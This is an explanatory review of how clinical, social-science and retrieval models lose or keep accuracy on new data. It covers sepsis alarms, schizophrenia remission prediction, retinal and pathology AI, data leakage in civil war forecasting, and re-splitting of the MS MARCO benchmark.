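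Even after tuning, the hospitals needed different alarm thresholds. Michigan had to raise an alarm at a score of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, while Emory could catch the same share with a threshold of 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss far more cases or get far more alarms than it expected. MetroHealth had the best AUC in the table but a smaller share of true alarms than Oregon, because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about half of MetroHealth's alarms would have been true.

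Two features of the study probably made the model look better than it was. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and ignored scores from the first hour for patients without a blood count, which excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. And because the model was already in use, its alarms may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study then counted as signs of sepsis. The overall rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level, which makes a large effect less likely. Even with these possible advantages, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alarms for each case that began within the next 12 hours.

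### Predicting who will respond to treatment

Antipsychotic drugs help some people with schizophrenia much more than others, and psychiatrists would like to predict whom they will help. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) analysed data on 1,513 patients from five international drug trials. Their models used 217 facts about each patient, such as symptoms, age and blood tests, to predict whether symptoms would be in remission after four weeks. They scored the predictions by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing gives 0.50.

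Models scored 0.72 on the patients they were trained on, 0.60 on held-back patients from the same trial, and 0.54 on patients from another trial. Training on four trials and testing on the fifth also gave 0.54. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients may have differed too much, that the trials may not have recorded the relevant facts, or that outcomes may depend on details of each trial. The trials were more alike than ordinary clinics are, so the result seemed to cast doubt on such models in general.

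In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) offered the simpler explanation that 217 facts are too many for so few patients. They pooled 18 trials and split the patients at random, so that training and test patients came from the same mixture of trials. With 33 facts, the type of model that Chekroud and colleagues had mainly used scored 0.58. After Hieronymus and colleagues added 184 columns of random numbers, it scored 0.54, even though nothing about the patients had shifted.

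They also trained a combination of five models on the 33 facts from up to 4,384 patients. It scored 0.63 on other patients from the same trials and 0.68 on 1,508 patients from three trials not used for training or tuning. When they left out each of the 18 trials in turn, 16 of the 18 results fell within the range expected from random splits.

This does not fully explain the earlier drop from 0.60 to 0.54, since the useless facts should also have hurt predictions within a trial. But the 0.60 is probably too high, because Chekroud and colleagues tried 400 settings for each model, chose the best by its score on held-back patients, and reported that same score. I find the explanation that the models had too many inputs persuasive, though Hieronymus and colleagues picked their 33 facts partly because those had looked promising in preliminary analyses, and their trials tested only two closely related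 drugs.

Another success involved more distinct groups of patients. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) trained one model on 594 people with established schizophrenia and another on 323 people in their first episode of psychosis, then tested each on the other group. Balanced accuracy for predicting remission was 62–69% within the groups and 64–66% across them. The signal seems weak but real, and it transfers between the groups. A model that is right two-thirds of the time may still be of limited help in choosing a drug.

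### Models that kept their accuracy

Eye screening has produced some of the best results. Diabetes can damage the retina, and software can detect the damage in photographs. In 2018 Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published a trial of one such system, IDx-DR, with 900 patients at ten American primary care clinics. They fixed the software and its performance targets beforehand, so there was no local recalibration. It detected 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others, against targets of 85% and 82.5%. The trial used the same model of camera at every clinic, which removed one of the main differences between hospitals.

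Google's retinal system, trained mostly on American and Indian photographs, also worked in Thailand. Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) tested it on 7,651 patients at nine sites in the national screening programme. It detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for retina specialists, with almost the same specificity. But in an earlier study of Thai clinics by Emma Beede and colleagues (2020), the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade, often because nurses had taken them in rooms that were not dark enough. Patients whose photographs are rejected are sent to a specialist, perhaps hours away, and accuracy on gradable photographs does not account for them.

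Pathology foundation models are networks pretrained on very large collections of tissue slides. Gabriele Campanella and colleagues (2025) adapted one to predict from a slide whether a lung tumour has an EGFR mutation, which determines the choice of drug. The AUC was 0.847 on new slides from the hospital that supplied the training data and 0.870 on slides from other institutions. In a prospective trial, where the model ran on new cases without influencing their care, the AUC was 0.890. The trial took place at the training hospital, so the result from other institutions is better evidence of transfer.

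Models trained on larger collections still encode which hospital a slide came from. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), Edwin de Jong and colleagues tested whether slides with similar representations in ten public models shared a tissue type or a medical centre. All ten models strongly encoded the centre, and only one encoded the biology more strongly, by a small margin. A classifier built on such features can still transfer well if centre and diagnosis are unrelated in its training data, but if they are related, as in the pneumonia images, it can use the centre to predict the diagnosis.

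In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a procedure in which software scored each mammogram and most low-risk images went to only one radiologist. In results published in 2025, the procedure with software detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual procedure, and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. Because the women were randomly assigned, the difference can be attributed to the new procedure. But the trial compared whole procedures, and radiologists may have corrected some of the software's mistakes, so the result does not show how accurate the software would be alone.

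## Reviews and audits of published results

Researchers estimate how often published models lose accuracy at other hospitals by collecting all the papers on a topic that meet stated criteria and counting the results. Tests at individual hospitals cannot provide this estimate. Other researchers audit published work by repeating the analysis on the original data.

### Radiology models on outside data

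Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, searched PubMed for peer-reviewed studies from January 2015 to April 2021 that had tested a deep learning model on images from outside the dataset used to develop it. They found 83 studies of 86 algorithms. Performance, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, was lower on the external images for 70 of the 86 algorithms (81%). It fell by at least 0.05 for 42 (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

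The 81% should be compared with 50%, because chance alone would lower about half of the scores even if new hospitals made no difference. A drop of 0.05 in AUC can be serious or minor, depending on the starting score. When AUC falls from 0.99 to 0.94, the model ranks six times as many pairs of patients wrongly, but a fall from 0.75 to 0.70 adds only a fifth more wrongly ranked pairs.

No characteristic of the studies was associated with the size of the drop. The diseases and measures varied too much for Yu and colleagues to combine the results into an average, and the outside datasets were typically smaller, which makes each comparison less certain. *Radiology artificial intelligence* reviewed 535 papers from 2015 to 2019. In the 77 studies that allowed a comparison, performance fell by an average of 6% on outside data, with results ranging from a gain of 4% to a loss of 44%.

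### Results that never reach a review

Many imaging papers report no external test. *Deep Learning Algorithms in the Diagnosis of Basal Cell Carcinoma Using Dermatoscopy* found external tests in one of 15 studies, and *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* found them in 11 of 35. Yu and colleagues had to exclude papers without an external test, because they have no external score to compare. A newer review by Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, also excluded such papers and covers studies from January 2022 to June 2025.

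The missing results matter if researchers are less likely to publish when a model does badly elsewhere, which is a form of publication bias. As an invented example, suppose that performance drops by 0.06 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that nobody publishes a drop above 0.10. A review of the published results would then find an average drop of about 0.04.

Statistical tests for publication bias are weak when there are few studies. *Performance of MRI-based deep learning models*, a review of breast cancer models, found no significant sign of publication bias (p = 0.42), but had only nine groups of patients to test, all from internal validation. Two of the reviewed papers reported external validation, but with too little data for the reviewers to use.

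### COVID-19 models

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed models that diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. Their search of journals and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020 returned 2,212 papers. Of these, 319 were relevant on a full reading, and 61 also met minimum standards of documentation. The reviewers concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

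Of the 215 deep learning papers that Roberts and colleagues rejected, 132 did not adequately explain how the final model was chosen.

Of the 61 remaining papers, 54 had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. Several compared COVID-19 patients with children who did not have the disease, so a model could do well by telling adults from children. Thirteen papers reported external validation, but in one the "external" dataset contained both datasets used for training.

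Roberts and colleagues assessed the evidence in the papers but did not run the models. Some of the models may have worked, but a hospital could not reliably tell which.

### Data leakage across the sciences

Data leakage is a link between a model's inputs and the answer that exists only because of how researchers collected or processed the data. The link helps the model on the test but not in the setting that the researchers make claims about. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, divide it into eight types:

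| Source of the problem | Types of leakage |
|---|---|
| Training and test data are not separate | No test set; processing both sets together; choosing features using both sets; duplicates across the sets |
| An input should not be available | For example, use of blood pressure drugs as a clue to high blood pressure |
| Test data do not match the claim | Test data older than training data; related cases in both sets, such as scans of one patient; selective sampling |

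Choosing features on the full dataset can make random numbers look useful. With 1,000 columns of random numbers and 40 patients, the best column will have a correlation of about 0.5 with the outcome by chance. If researchers pick that column using all 40 patients before setting some aside for testing, the chance correlation will tend to appear in the test patients too.

The mismatches in the last row of the table are the most directly relevant to OOD claims. For example, a test on new scans of patients already in the training data cannot support a claim about new patients.

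In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 papers that had found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies. They did not search systematically, because each field has its own names for these errors, and they describe the count as a lower bound. Their list at Princeton University, updated in May 2024, has 41 papers from 30 fields and 648 affected studies.

Twenty of the 41 papers on the list also state how many studies they examined. Together they found problems in 560 of 1,014 studies, or 55%. The share ranged from 15% in one review of neuroimaging to 100% in satellite imaging. Researchers are more likely to audit a field where they already suspect errors, so the 55% is not an estimate for science as a whole. One review in law accounts for 156 of the 648 affected studies.

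The totals also depend on what counts as an affected study. In an earlier version of their paper, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), Kapoor and Narayanan counted all 62 papers in the published version of the COVID-19 review by Roberts and colleagues as affected. The running list includes only 16 of them.

Prestigious journals have also published work affected by leakage. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a 2023 post on the AI Snake Oil blog, mentions a cancer paper in *Nature* that had over 600 citations before anyone discovered the leakage.

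### Predicting civil wars

To measure how much leakage had changed results in one field, and not only how many papers it affected, Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers on civil war prediction from January 2016 to May 2021 and found 124. Fifteen predicted civil war and used separate test data, and 12 of those shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 had leakage, which nobody could have found just by reading the papers. These four were also the only ones to claim that complex models beat logistic regression, a much older method that combines the inputs in a weighted sum.

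In the first of the four, David Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) trained a random forest on 90 variables, such as the share of agricultural exports in a country's economy. Over 95% of the values in their test set were missing, including every value for 70 of the variables. They imputed the missing values, estimating them from the other data, but they did this for the training and test sets together and used the outcome, war or peace, in the estimates. The outcome of each test case therefore helped to determine its inputs.

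The agricultural exports variable shows the effect. In the original training data, its values for war and peace overlapped considerably, but the imputed values for the two did not overlap at all. A random forest can learn that peace goes with a narrow range of values, but logistic regression can't, because its prediction can only rise or only fall as an input increases.

Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the problem with simulated data. They drew a single input from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for peace and 1 for war. With half the cases in each class, even an ideal classifier is right only 69% of the time. Deleting 95% of the values should reduce that to about 51%, since the classifier would have to guess wherever the input was missing. But when they imputed the missing values in the training and test sets together, measured accuracy rose as they deleted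 more.

Michael Colaresi and Zuhaib Mahmood (2017) and Yu Wang (2019) reused the imputed training data. Aaron Kaufman and colleagues (2019) made a different mistake by including inputs that directly recorded whether a civil war was under way. The table shows the best result for each type of model before and after correction.

| Study | Complex model, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, reported | Logistic regression, corrected |
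|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (AUC) | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (AUC) | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang (AUC) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues (accuracy) | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

After correction, the complex models lost almost all of their advantage. In Wang's study it shrank from 0.14 to 0.01, and the remaining 0.01 depended on mixing years in the training and test data. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained on the years before 1988 and tested on later ones, the best complex model scored 0.77 and the best logistic regression 0.80. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, no corrected model beat predicting that each country would repeat the previous year's outcome, which was right 97.5% of the time.

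The corrected scores are uncertain. Kapoor and Narayanan caution that a test set missing 95% of its values is poor even with proper imputation. Civil wars are also rare. One of the other eight papers had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data, so its AUC of 0.85 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95. The re-analysis removes the published evidence that complex models predict civil war better, but it can't rule out a modest advantage.

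### Which shifts language researchers test

In *A taxonomy and review of generalisation research in NLP* (2023), Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues classified more than 700 experiments on language models by the kind of generalisation and shift they tested. They searched for papers that mention generalisation in the title or abstract, so they would have missed relevant work that uses other words. Transfer to a new domain was the most common subject, while transfer to new languages or grammatical structures was much rarer. Covariate shift was common, but label shift was rare. In some experiments, the researchers had assumed a shift without checking, often because they had no access to the pretraining data.

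These counts show where evidence is scarce, but not how well models did. Most of the experiments also predate current language models.

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), by Han Yu and colleagues, groups evaluation methods by the data they need from the new domain: labelled data, only unlabelled data (as average thresholded confidence does), or none.

### Re-splitting a search benchmark

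Researchers can often make a more demanding test from an existing dataset by dividing it differently. Zhan, Xie and colleagues did this for search engines in *Evaluating Interpolation and Extrapolation Performance of Neural Retrieval Models* (2022). They started with MS MARCO, which has about 500,000 training queries from Bing and 8.8 million passages, and two small test sets, TREC 2019 and 2020, which have 97 queries in total.

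Many of the test queries were nearly the same as training queries. For example, the test set has "meaning of shebang" and the training set has "what is a shebang". Human annotators compared each test query with up to 20 similar training queries. They found one with exactly the same intent for 51% of the 2019 test queries and 37% of the 2020 test queries. The true figures are probably higher, since the annotators did not see the other training queries.

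Zhan and colleagues count a test query as extrapolation if no training query is similar to it. They measured similarity by the distance between queries in a network's learned representation. They built two training sets of equal size, one from the queries closest to the test queries and one that excluded those close queries. They trained each model separately on each set and tested it on the same queries both times, so a difference in scores cannot come from harder test queries.

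The scores below are for 45,000 training queries. They run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the most relevant passages are near the top of the first ten results.

| Model | Trained on similar queries | Trained on dissimilar queries | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT reranker | 0.692 | 0.680 | −2% |
| ColBERT | 0.649 | 0.633 | −2% |
| Dense retrieval | 0.647 | 0.558 | −14% |
| SPLADE | 0.615 | 0.512 | −17% |

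Dense retrieval performs almost as well as ColBERT when the training queries resemble the test queries, but far worse when they don't. The reranker and ColBERT compare the individual words of a query with those of a passage, whereas dense retrieval and SPLADE summarise the query and the passage separately before comparing them. The similarity measure used for the split came from a dense retrieval model, so the split may be especially hard for models of that kind.

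Zhan and colleagues tested whether the dissimilar split predicts performance on new data by training 24 dense retrieval models on each kind of training set and running them on 14 other collections. On Natural Questions, a set of questions answered from Wikipedia, the rank correlation between the models' scores and their original test scores was 0.94 for models trained on dissimilar queries and 0.79 for those trained on similar ones. On a collection of COVID-19 research, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.54 respectively. Across nine of the 14 collections, they ranged from 0.72 to 0.94 with dissimilar training queries and from 0.54 to 0.79 with similar ones.

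The other five collections did not fit the pattern. On three of them, the correlations were negative with either training set, so models that did better on the original test tended to do worse. Zhan and colleagues suggest that four of the five define a relevant result differently from MS MARCO. In one, for example, the relevant result is the best argument against the query. Re-splitting MS MARCO cannot test how a model handles this kind of change, known as concept shift, because all its labels follow the original definition of relevance.
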